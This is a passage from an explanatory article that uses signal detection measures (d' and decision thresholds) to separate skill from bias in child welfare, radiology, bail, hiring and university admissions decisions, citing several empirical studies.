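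The thresholds are again harder to compare. Average risk was 15.5% for Black children and 17.5% for white children. Combined with the placement rates, these averages give a d' of 0.79 for Black children and 0.60 for white children, and an implied threshold of about 38% for both. But if d' were 0.69 for both groups, the same overall placement rates would imply thresholds of 34% for Black children and 41% for white children. Baron and colleagues' own model, which allows for differences between investigators, supports the second reading. Using it, they estimate similar d' for the two groups and attribute most of the disparity to racial bias, including mistaken beliefs about risk.

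Records of race can also be wrong. In a follow-up, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) compared the race that investigators recorded with the race that families gave to public schools. Investigators recorded a different race for 9% of white children and 11% of Black children, usually "multiracial" or "other". Studies that drop those children miss part of the disparity, about 24% of it among children at risk. The misclassified Black children were, if anything, at slightly lower risk, so investigators do not seem to have misrecorded race to hide their harshest decisions.

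### Skill and preference in radiology

Many studies that use random assignment assume that decision-makers differ only in their thresholds, though they may also differ in skill. Under that assumption, if two radiologists see similar patients and one diagnoses pneumonia more often, the extra diagnoses are borderline cases, and the share that are correct shows roughly where the threshold lies.

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and two radiologists diagnose it whenever the chance is at least 20%. The first has a d' of 3 and the second a d' of 2.

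| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Patients diagnosed | Correct diagnoses, as a share of all patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First radiologist | 89% | 4% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Second radiologist | 72% | 8% | 14.4% | 7.2% |

The second radiologist makes 2.1 percentage points more diagnoses than the first, but 1.7 points fewer correct ones. An analyst who assumed the two were equally skilled would conclude from these figures that borderline patients had a minus 80% chance of pneumonia. This is impossible, but a smaller difference in skill would produce a wrong threshold that looked reasonable.

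In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) found this pattern in records from American veterans' hospitals. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, which could not happen if they all had the same skill and differed only in their thresholds. Chan and colleagues estimated that differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses. They also found that radiologists regarded a miss as worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones sensibly made the diagnosis on weaker evidence. In the example above, the evidence threshold t is 1.77 for the first radiologist and 1.41 for the second, although they weigh the two errors identically. Better training would help the second radiologist more than an instruction to be as strict as the first, which would only add to the misses.

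The New York judges also seem to differ in skill, since among judges with similar release rates, misconduct rates varied more than chance would explain. When Arnold and colleagues assumed that all judges were equally skilled at judging defendants of a given race, they found a 10.5-point gap between the thresholds for white and Black defendants. When they let skill vary, the gap fell to 7.4 points but kept the same direction.

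### What could count as truth in hiring and admissions

Bail judges have a fairly narrow legal task, but employers and universities want several things at once. For a job, the truth might be how long someone stays, how much they sell or how their manager rates them. For a university place, it might be first-year marks, graduation or, for law students, passing the bar exam.

Arnold and colleagues discuss *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a US Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule kept out many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the work, and the Court held that it was illegal. On this view, the relevant truth is job performance, so an employer can't defend its recruiters by showing that they faithfully applied an irrelevant rule.

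Employers have tenure and performance records only for the people they hired. Outcomes are slightly easier to find for rejected university applicants, because many of them study somewhere else. In the United States, the National Student Clearinghouse collects enrolment and degree records from most colleges, so a researcher could find out whether a rejected applicant graduated. But someone who graduates from a less demanding college might have failed at the one that rejected them, or might have done better there with more support.

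### Later outcomes of people who got in

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers stayed about 15% longer after the firms started using the test. Managers could still choose a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one, and might have had good reasons, such as an impressive interview. But among managers with similar applicants, those who more often overruled the test hired workers who left sooner.

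This suggests that many of the exceptions were mistakes or favouritism. In signal detection terms, the managers' judgement seems to have reduced the sensitivity of the firms' decisions. The study does not show whether managers required more evidence from some groups than from others, because it compared managers rather than groups of applicants, and a manager could make poor exceptions for both men and women.

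For admissions, Bhattacharya, Kanaya and Stevens (2017) came closer to a test of thresholds in *Are University Admissions Academically Fair?* They used records from a large undergraduate programme at the University of Oxford and treated first-year exam marks as the truth. Examiners marked the papers without knowing whose they were. The researchers estimated the expected marks of applicants who only just got in, because comparing the average marks of everyone admitted would run into the same problem as comparing average find rates in police searches.

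Those expected marks were about 3.7 percentage points higher for men than for women, and about 1.7 points higher for applicants from private schools than for those from state schools. Tutors therefore seem to have set a higher standard for men and for applicants from private schools. Acceptance rates were about equal across these groups, so this difference in standards would not have been visible in a comparison of selection rates.

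This is strong evidence of different standards if tutors should be predicting first-year marks. But tutors may reasonably care about later years too, and might expect state-school students to catch up. The method also assumes that the information tutors had but the records omit did not systematically favour one group. Because rejected applicants never sat the exams, the study estimates a threshold but no hit rate, false-alarm rate or d'.

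### The data a full analysis would need

No published field study appears to have estimated both d' and the threshold for each group of applicants in real hiring or admissions. Arnold and colleagues suggest that their method could work for employers if applicants reach decision-makers more or less at random and the employer's goal is known and well measured among the people it hires. Many firms could meet the first condition by having a computer distribute applications among recruiters.

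Low acceptance rates would still make it difficult to estimate the share of all applicants who are capable. In the New York courts, researchers only had to extend the trend from judges who released 80% or 90% of defendants to a release rate of 100%. Suppose a firm hires 10% of its female applicants and 60% of those women are capable. The share of capable women among all female applicants could then be anything from 6% to 96%. If the share is 10%, d' is 1.96 and the recruiters' implied threshold is 31%. If it is 30%, d' is 0.74 and the implied threshold is 51%. Comparing recruiters who hire 5% with recruiters who hire 15% would narrow this range only under strong assumptions about the other 85%.

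The most reliable solution would be to record the recruiters' decisions and then hire some applicants at random, including some the recruiters had rejected. Detecting a difference of 0.30 in the criterion c takes about 100 capable people in each group, so if one applicant in six is capable, the firm would have to hire about 600 applicants at random from each group. That might be possible for short trials in jobs with high turnover, but it would hardly be possible for surgeons or pilots.

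A cheaper option is to give every applicant a sample of the work, such as answering customer complaints, and have people who don't know the applicants' names or groups mark the results. This would supply a reference answer for rejected applicants too. The firm would also need to check that the marks predicted the later performance of the people it hired equally well for each group.

The firm should keep a record of its decisions at every stage of hiring, whichever source of truth it uses. Bias in choosing whom to interview may not show in records of the final decisions alone, just as bias in police stops may not show in records of searches.
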